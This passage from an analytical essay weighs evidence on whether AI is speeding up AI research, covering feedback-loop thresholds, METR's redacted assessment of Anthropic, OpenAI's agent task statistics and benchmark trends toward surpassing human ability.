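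If the loop needs 15% and gets 9%, its strength is about 0.6. Naam's estimate that it must become 5 to 10 times stronger implies a strength between 0.1 and 0.2, if he means the same thing by strength. Both figures are below the threshold of 1. At 0.6, each improvement leads to another 0.6 as large, then one 0.36 as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original improvement. At 0.1 to 0.2, the total is only 1.1 to 1.25 times the original.

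A loop can therefore make progress much faster without sustaining itself. METR's November 2026 assessment, published after Naam and Cunningham's group had written, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that critics attributed the speedup to faster-growing spending on computing power. Even if AI caused the whole doubling, that wouldn't prove that the loop had become self-sustaining.

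The calibration is fragile, as the researchers acknowledge. One input is enough to change the answer. They list several published estimates of how fast the efficiency of algorithms improves, and the threshold depends heavily on which one they use:

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | What it covers | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Main stage of training, small models | 42% |
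| 2.5 times | Main stage of training, largest models | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | Main stage of training | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages | 7% |

Under the last estimate, the observed 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But the 9% is weak evidence of such acceleration, because it comes from self-reported gains that are probably too high.

An average over 16 points can also hide recent acceleration. Suppose the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again. The overall average would still be 9% per point, but the average for the last four would be about 19%, which is above the main threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect of each point has been growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their conclusion is best read as a finding about the past two years.

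In July 2026, OpenAI reported that coding agents' share of its research computing power had risen a hundredfold in six months. This is a sign that the effect is growing, since the company is unlikely to have made that change if the agents were useless. But it also means that research effort may now be growing much faster than the calibration assumed. If algorithms aren't improving faster to match, the return to research is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

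So far the calculation has held the number of chips constant. Cunningham and colleagues also describe economic loops, in which better AI earns more money, and companies spend it on chips and data that improve AI further. Combined with the software loop, these loops could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. One company's revenue can drive them even if the wider economy barely changes. But they are slower than the software loop, and money isn't the only constraint. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

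### Narrow gains and growth spurts

An AI system might become far better at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms and so feed back into the loop, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy but don't feed back. Progress in narrow capabilities could accelerate while medicine and law kept advancing at about the same pace. Better algorithms might also improve broad capabilities less and less over time, for example because good data about that work is scarce.

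The researchers think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, mainly in areas where a computer can easily check the results, such as programming, mathematics and games.

Even a narrow acceleration might stop early. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls by 45%. If the process no longer needs any computing power, the total falls by half. The limit of 2 from the four-week project therefore applies here too, this time to computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress accelerates until the other process uses nearly all the computing power.

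Some improvements also have low ceilings. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, improving it can at most double its speed. AI agents are probably most helpful with this kind of problem, since they can measure the results immediately. Designing a new type of model has a much higher ceiling, but the results are harder to check. A year of rapid progress could therefore mean either that AI is using up the easy gains or that it has started to contribute to every part of the process, and we couldn't tell which from the overall pace.

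### Patel's replies

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defended his prediction of superintelligence by 2030. His earlier essay, quoted in Noahpinion, compares AI research with mathematics, where AI systems went from making mistakes in simple addition to solving famous open problems within about three years. Patel argues that they improved because they could practise thousands of times on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that AI research has the same property.

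Patel also estimates that each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work as a human one. Today's systems already work about ten times as fast as people, and they can work all 168 hours of the week, around four times as many as in a normal working week.

This argument is about labour, so its strength depends on σ, which measures how easily labour can substitute for chips. If the number of chips stays fixed and labour and chips have equal weight, 50 times the labour gives about 16 times the research effort when σ is 2, about 7 times when it is 1, and just under 2 times when it is 0.5. A sceptic who thinks σ is about 0.5 could therefore accept everything Patel writes about speed and still expect research effort only to double.

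Large numbers of automated researchers might not help much either. Naam argued in October, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, that running many agents in parallel solves problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems quickly shrink and may stop. Patel's figure avoids some of this objection because it is for a single researcher working longer and faster, who can build on their own results but would still have to wait for experiments.

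Patel's most interesting argument is his comparison with mathematics, but a critic named Cindy Wu raised a good objection to it. Wu wrote that an AI can improve its score on a measure only after somebody has defined one that it can't game, and that defining such a measure is most of the work in making AGI. Patel replied that good measures already exist. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which is what the first stage of training is designed to improve. They could also test how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained on nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

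Those are real measures of general ability, and they answer part of Wu's objection. But a computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, while checking a result in AI research can take far more. Testing a new training method means training a model, and testing whether the method works at full size may mean training a very large one. The relativity test would need a new model for every method under comparison. AI research may be as checkable as mathematics and still be much slower to practise, because the checks need chips, which are in short supply.

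Patel's second reply concerns the gap between narrow and broad capabilities. He agrees that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematical problem but can't replace his video editor. He still argues that better learning methods developed for one task often help with others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate text, and it also worked for images and much else. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and those methods also proved useful elsewhere. Patel thinks that if AI became excellent at finding such methods, it could make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

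The examples show that a discovery in a narrow field can have broad effects, but not that most do, since methods that worked only for translation tend to be forgotten. Robin Hanson raises a related doubt in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias. He observes that a country wouldn't get rich by training its people mainly in mathematics, even though people good at mathematics tend to learn other difficult things well. He asks whether intelligence consists of a few general ways of learning or a large collection of separate skills. If it is mostly separate skills, somebody has to supply practice and data for each one.

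Patel and the sceptics draw opposite conclusions from the importance of data. Cunningham and colleagues list it among the reasons to doubt an acceleration, citing an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Patel helped run a study comparing datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which also found that better data explained more of the improvement in the first stage of training than better model designs did. But he points out that the data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and used AI to generate more of it. Machine learning researchers can do this work without being experts in law or biology, so AI could plausibly take it over.

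That reply is strong for the general text that models learn from first, but weaker for the later training that teaches them particular jobs. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that generated data works best when checking an answer is easier than producing one. An AI can write a million mathematics problems and keep the ones whose answers check out. It can't do the same for video editing unless it can already tell a good edit from a bad one.

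### Parameters and shapes

Naam and Cunningham's group disagree mainly about the value of a parameter. Both think the loop is too weak to sustain itself today, but their figures imply very different distances from the threshold. Garicano and Imas likewise disagree with Eth and Davidson about how quickly ideas get harder to find compared with how quickly AI adds research effort. Better measurements could settle both disputes for now, but the parameters may change as AI improves.

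Whitfill and Wu get opposite results depending on how they structure their model. In one version they assume that researchers need computing power, and in the other that they need experiments as large as the leading models. More data of the same kind could make both estimates more precise without bringing them closer together. The dispute over narrow and broad capabilities is also about model structure, because representing capability with a single number implies that AI systems that are better at AI research will be better at everything else. Patel's figure of 50 is a parameter, but his argument also depends on a model in which labour can make up for scarce chips.

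Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways to find out how well research labour can substitute for computing power. An AI company could randomly give its research teams different amounts of each and compare their progress. It could make this cheaper by varying the number of AI agents instead of people. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If labour and computing power are close substitutes, the gains from doubling each separately should add up to roughly the gain from doubling both. If they are strong complements, doubling either one alone should achieve almost nothing.

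Finding out whether narrow gains spread requires a different test, and Patel's video editor would be a reasonable place to start. If new models keep getting better at AI research and also learn to do the editor's job without special training, that would support his view. If they improve at editing only after a company has collected thousands of examples of good and bad edits, the sceptics have the better explanation, even if AI research is accelerating.

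## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Until late 2026, most of what outsiders knew about AI's effect on AI research came from the companies doing the research. The best independent evidence is now METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. The data covered training compute, headcount, spending on running AI agents, and test scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

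METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Those two numbers are the staff's judgement, not a calculated confidence interval, though some accounts presented them as one. The team disagreed about the estimate, but most members settled on "about two".

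METR had reasons to expect less acceleration. Returns to research diminish and progress depends heavily on computing power, so METR thought a clear acceleration would probably need a remarkable increase in some other input. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

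### The trend in Anthropic's scores

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on this index for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval allows for scatter in the scores, but the answer also depends on which models go into the trend and what shape the trend has:

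| Way of measuring | Times faster than before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without those models | 1.7 |
| A one-off jump, then a steeper trend | 1.6, plus the jump |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Lowest and highest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 and 2.9 |

The second figure comes from the document Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic finished training between July and October but hasn't released. Outsiders can't test these models, and Mowshowitz concedes that anyone looking only at the public ones could see one jump and otherwise no change in pace.

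That step came with Mythos, a new family of models above Opus, which had been Anthropic's largest. A straight line through a sudden jump looks like a steeper trend, even if progress was equally fast before and after. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's chart in several ways to see how much this matters. A jump alone doesn't fit the data, as METR had already argued. But a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one fits quite well, and would mean AI has sped up the underlying research by less than the headline suggests.

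The comparison with other developers is harder to interpret. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep and favour a figure near 1.4. Or other companies may tune their models to do well on benchmarks, in which case their scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress and don't count against the 1.9 figure.

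Nearly all of these estimates point to some acceleration. The evidence for a full doubling is weaker, especially for work that can't be graded automatically. METR says its estimate might be too high, partly because the index focuses on checkable tasks. It also gives reasons the estimate might be too low, including signs that some growth rates have risen again recently and cases where AECI rose more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

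### What caused the speed-up

Anthropic's training compute was already growing every year before October 2025. If it had kept growing at the same rate, scores should have kept rising at about the same rate. Compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up, and METR, which saw the figures, is confident that faster compute growth isn't the explanation.

That rules out only one possible cause. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure very uncertain.

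This guess implies that AI by itself has not doubled the pace. Suppose that progress used to run at a speed of 1 and now runs at 1.9. AI then accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without it, progress would run at about 1.18, so the AI-attributable acceleration is 1.9 divided by 1.18, or about 1.6. (The true figure would be higher if AI was already helping before October 2025, because then the old speed of 1 would include some of its help.)

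The sceptics included researchers at rival companies. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes Hyperdimensional in his own name, mentions his colleague David Holtz and Google DeepMind's Seb Krier, who also posted in a personal capacity. Ball says the sceptics argue that the public version of the study lacks empirical rigour, largely because Anthropic removed so much of it, and that Anthropic's progress seems to follow its spending on compute, which is growing even faster.

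METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer the second complaint. Companies also need compute for experiments and for running the AI agents that write their code, generate their training data and analyse their results. Ball points out that every leading company has enormously increased the compute it uses to run agents, called inference compute, since METR's baseline period. Total spending could therefore have accelerated even though training compute didn't.

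This objection shows that the speed-up required money and chips, but it doesn't rule out AI as the cause. Running many more copies of Claude on research is a way of using AI, so METR would be right to credit AI with the result. However, a doubling that Anthropic bought with a huge increase in inference compute wouldn't be self-sustaining in Cunningham and colleagues' sense.

### What Anthropic removed

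METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR could say that Anthropic had removed material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

Only the conclusion of that analysis remains. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress in the next twelve months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. Most sceptics of an intelligence explosion base their argument on bottlenecks, so this is probably the part of the report that outsiders would most like to check.

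In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands relative to its safety policy.

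This is a reasonable ground for keeping the details from competitors, but not from everybody. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company declined. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he asked instead to see it in confidence by 11 December.

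METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. It also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them, so access to the full report might not settle the argument. For now, readers can examine the rise in scores themselves, as dprkay did, but they have to take the 80% on trust.

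### Why staff report twelvefold gains

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures than METR does. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's best internal model in October estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, double their estimate a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

METR considered these figures very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They come from informal polls on the company's Slack, which people answered with little thought. In May, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the way it framed its questions. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

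The question is ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, proposed a strict reading. By that reading, the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and losing them in exchange for technical staff who worked four times as fast, at meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood thought a gain that large was very unlikely. An employee who says "12 times" probably means something looser, such as finishing in an hour a coding task that once took a day and a half.

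Even if the 12-fold speedup on such tasks is accurate, it is compatible with METR's estimate of a twofold speedup overall. If AI makes 55% of the work go 12 times as fast and the other 45% does not speed up, the work as a whole goes about twice as fast. The same reasoning applies to the eightfold rise in merged code. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* called that rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain, and others at METR also disagree with what Kwa inferred from it.

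### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In a public risk report in August, the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it might plausibly have passed two overall. METR read both versions and calculated from the private one that a leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" is consistent with 1.97, but most readers would have imagined a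 lower number. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

A few days before METR published its assessment, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. Ball quotes the company as now saying that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration. A company has a legal interest in listing every risk in such a filing, and "may" commits it to little. Anthropic may also want investors to think that its technology is advancing quickly. The statement would be weak evidence alone, but it fits METR's findings and is a clear change from August.

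Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. If the threshold is a factor of two, as the August wording suggests, whether she is right depends on how much of the speedup AI caused, as well as on how fast progress is. Progress could be twice as fast as before while AI contributed only a factor of 1.6.

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude models rate the work, so the index depends partly on how well they judge who led it. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation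 plausible by the end of that year.

That extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the first quarter was. The index also measures Claude's share of the work, not the speed of research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else stayed at human speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would go 10 times as fast. Most of the effect on speed would therefore come from the last tasks to be automated, and the index so far provides the least information about those.

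### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published more detail about its own use of AI than Anthropic has, though no outsider has examined it in the same way. In September it said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* report of 18 November, the share of real research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

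These are tasks that researchers wanted done, so the figures are more realistic than a benchmark, but the mix of tasks can change. If researchers learn what agents are good at and give them more of it, the success rate rises even if the agents haven't improved. OpenAI acknowledges that this may explain part of the gain. If researchers instead trusted better agents with harder work, the success rate could understate the improvement. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the company's data to argue that the length of task its agents complete reliably has grown much more slowly than influential forecasts predicted.

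Agents' success rates varied widely by task, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain errors that take people a lot of effort to correct. Such a failure is worse than an obvious one, and success rates don't measure the difference.

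OpenAI sorts its evidence into the inputs to research, the research process and the outputs. The inputs have grown rapidly. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent usage a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from $1,500 in September, and the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. Agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May.

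The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. Agent labour has increased elevenfold, but OpenAI's rate of progress is only 17% above the general trend.

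This is less damning than it sounds, partly because most of the increase in agent work is so recent that models trained with its help may not exist yet. Anthropic's and Epoch's indexes also measure different things. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's contains more coding and long computer tasks, while top scores on Epoch's depend more on mathematics. Progress may have accelerated most in the skills that Anthropic's index emphasises, but OpenAI's figures show no sign of a doubling in those skills.

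OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents do the work of 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Someone who believed in a twelvefold gain should have been willing to give up eleven of every twelve colleagues. The question was hypothetical, and people may want to keep their colleagues for reasons other than output, but asking what they would give up seems to produce more sober answers than a Slack poll.

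On the day of the report, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated High for AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy. Under the framework as published in 2025, a model reaches High when it helps researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports a small survey that made a closely similar comparison, in which 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

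A High rating therefore describes an AI that assists researchers. The framework's next level, Critical, requires fully automated AI research. The evidence for that would be either a research agent better than human scientists or a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company could hire a good engineer for every researcher and still be far from Critical.

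According to the same Infobae article, researchers credited people with every important idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2, some of those who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring still credited only people. These are recollections from a few people, but they concern coming up with ideas, the part of research that has been slowest to move to machines. One researcher had no confidence that humans would keep their advantage for long.

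### Weak and strong recursion

Ball calls it "weak recursion" when a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. For example, metalsmiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new track. "Strong recursion" is when a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself, which he believes has never happened. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and OpenAI, but almost no evidence of strong recursion.

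The evidence supports him on this. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish also read METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

One of Ball's arguments, however, seems to rest on a misreading. METR found faster improvement on "well-specified tasks", and Ball suspects that human researchers and managers do most of the specifying. But METR's phrase describes the tests that measure the finished models, not the work that Claude does inside the company. A model built entirely by other machines could be tested on the same tasks.

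Ball's distinction also doesn't help much in predicting whether progress will run away, because it concerns who is in charge. Weak recursion could sustain itself if each improvement made human researchers so much more productive that the next one came sooner, while progress could slow down under strong recursion if the AI system running the whole process found each successor harder to improve than the last. Ball accepts that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the coming year than ever before. He cares about the distinction mainly because he opposes laws that would ban the use of AI to improve AI, and it is sensible for that purpose.

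### What a doubling implies about the loop

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of loop strength is more useful here. A loop with a strength of 0.5 is too weak to sustain itself, but a company whose staff and chips kept growing at a steady rate would still eventually settle at double its old pace.

A loop with a strength above 1 would also pass through a doubling on its way to four and eight times the old pace, and at that moment it would look the same as a weaker loop. METR's result makes it hard to argue that AI contributes almost nothing to AI research, but it doesn't show which kind of loop Anthropic has. Even the weaker loop matters for the ten-year question, because progress at twice the old pace until late 2036 would equal twenty years of progress at the old pace.

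A second measurement would help to separate the two explanations. If Anthropic's models gain about 29 points by October 2027, matching the recent yearly trend on METR's chart, the doubling will look like a single step. A gain nearer 60 would suggest that the speed-up is reinforcing itself, unless the company had simply hired more people and bought chips much faster. METR would therefore need hiring and chip figures as well as the scores, which may themselves become less reliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

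## Surpassing human intelligence without an explosion

Machines could surpass people by the end of 2036 even if the improvement loop never sustains itself. Ordinary progress would be enough if it lasted and machines didn't have too far to go. How far they have to go depends on what "surpass" means, and people use the word in at least three ways:

- Machines beat skilled people on most benchmarks.
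- Machines do most paid cognitive work at least as well as the people who do it now, for no more money.
- Machines beat the best people at everything.

Machines already do very well on benchmarks, and in mathematics they have gone beyond them. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Others have since verified the proof.

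Paid work is harder for AI models. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to see whether they could automate its staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the answer was "not yet". The same newsletter reports that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

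Cost matters too. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. In METR's NanoGPT test, the expenditure horizons of six models ranged from $0 to $3,300.

Beating people at everything is a poor test if taken literally, because a machine would fail it over a single exception. Marcus and Brundage's ten expert tasks are a more practical test. Anil Seth told Live Science that today's systems are very good at things like coding and mathematical proofs but much weaker at commonsense reasoning.

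For a ten-year forecast, most paid cognitive work seems the most useful standard. It is broad enough to matter, and employers would notice when machines met it. (Surveys of AI researchers use definitions of their own.)

### The public trends

The smoothest trend is in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI, the record was about 126 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 150 in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. Fable 5.2 is above that trend, but they caution that it is only one data point. (OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nine days later, so the record may have moved again.)

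A gain of 14 points every year is steady progress only if each point represents the same amount of ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares capability with temperature, where each additional degree Celsius is the same amount hotter. No measure of AI capability has that property. If a point represents more ability at 170 than at 130, progress has sped up even though the line is straight.

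METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model's success rate is 50%, has grown exponentially. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR times skilled people on each task, gives models the same tasks, and estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to each model's success rates as the tasks get longer. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

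METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. To find where a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs many tasks that the model can't do, but Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest ones. By May, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Williams cites it as evidence that the horizon has doubled every three to four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019.

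ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can teach itself new skills in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. The best score was below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, and about 30% in July. In September, the foundation reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and helps manage the model's input and memory. The foundation's standard harness, used for every company's models, produced the lower score. The higher score came from a harness with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. The lower score is better for comparing models, while the higher one better indicates what a company could get out of its own model.

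FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of advanced mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch had corrected the test in June and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The correction addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so some of the earlier failures may have been due to faulty problems.

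Progress on these tests may not extend to other kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, mainly in programming and mathematics. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check automatically.

### From tests to jobs

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's best-known chart uses 50% success as its standard, although the main problem with today's AI is reliability. A person who failed at half of all assignments wouldn't keep a job for long. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that raising the standard from 50% to 80% cut the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 27 minutes.

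If a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task and its 50% horizon is 16 hours, it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take people less than about 14 minutes. If horizons at every success rate kept doubling every four months, the 99% horizon would reach 16 hours about two years later, so unreliability would delay machines but not stop them. Marcus points out that nobody has the data to show whether the 95% and 99% horizons are growing at the same rate as the 50% horizon.

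He also thinks that much of the recent progress came from tools such as code interpreters, not from larger models. This is a good reason to doubt that larger models alone will keep the trend going, but it matters less to whether machines will surpass people, because people use tools too.

METR's original tasks were also tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists several differences that METR itself acknowledged: a computer could score every task, no task involved working with other agents, and few tasks penalized mistakes or limited resources. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since a model that can't do tidy tasks is unlikely to manage untidy ones, but success on tidy tasks clearly doesn't show that a model could do most jobs.

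Naam has tried to use company data to measure the gap between benchmark results and real work. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in its favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap may arise because the task lengths are based on people who work at different speeds. An expert can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR uses for comparison. Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which would take 20 months at one doubling every four months. The slow growth Naam found in OpenAI's data is more serious, because it means the gap is widening.

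Models show a similar weakness on the new METR tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test is part of AI research, so this weakness matters for the improvement loop as well as for ordinary jobs.

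Gains in coding have also been slow to reach finished products. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Writing code is only one step in making software that people want. But the study covers people who use AI as a tool, so it is weak evidence about a machine that could also decide what to build, test it and find customers.

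A more intelligent model can be less useful. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that GPT-6.2 Astra was intelligent but had taken "steps back on many forms of usefulness", and he still mostly used an older Anthropic model.

### Four routes beyond the human level

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence:

| Route | Main uncertainty |
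|---|---|
| More computing power, larger models and more data | How much ability each increase in scale will buy |
| New kinds of algorithm | Nobody can predict a breakthrough, or the problems it would bring |
| Large groups of AI systems working together | Researchers understand little about how such groups behave |
| Recursive self-improvement | There is no precedent to fit a forecast to |

Recursive self-improvement is the only route that needs the feedback loop. The routes can also combine, since a company with more computing power can run larger groups of agents and test more algorithms.

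The DeepMind group bases its case for scale on effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. They estimate that each year computing per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these increase effective compute about 11-fold a year, which they round down to tenfold. At that rate, effective compute would be 10 billion times today's after ten years. For every copy of an AI system that runs now, companies could then run more copies than there are people on Earth.

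Genewein and colleagues argue that billions of human-level systems, each working far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence even if no single one surpassed a human. This is plausible for work that divides easily, but less convincing for problems that need one good idea. They also leave open whether near-identical copies gain as much from working together as people with different skills do.

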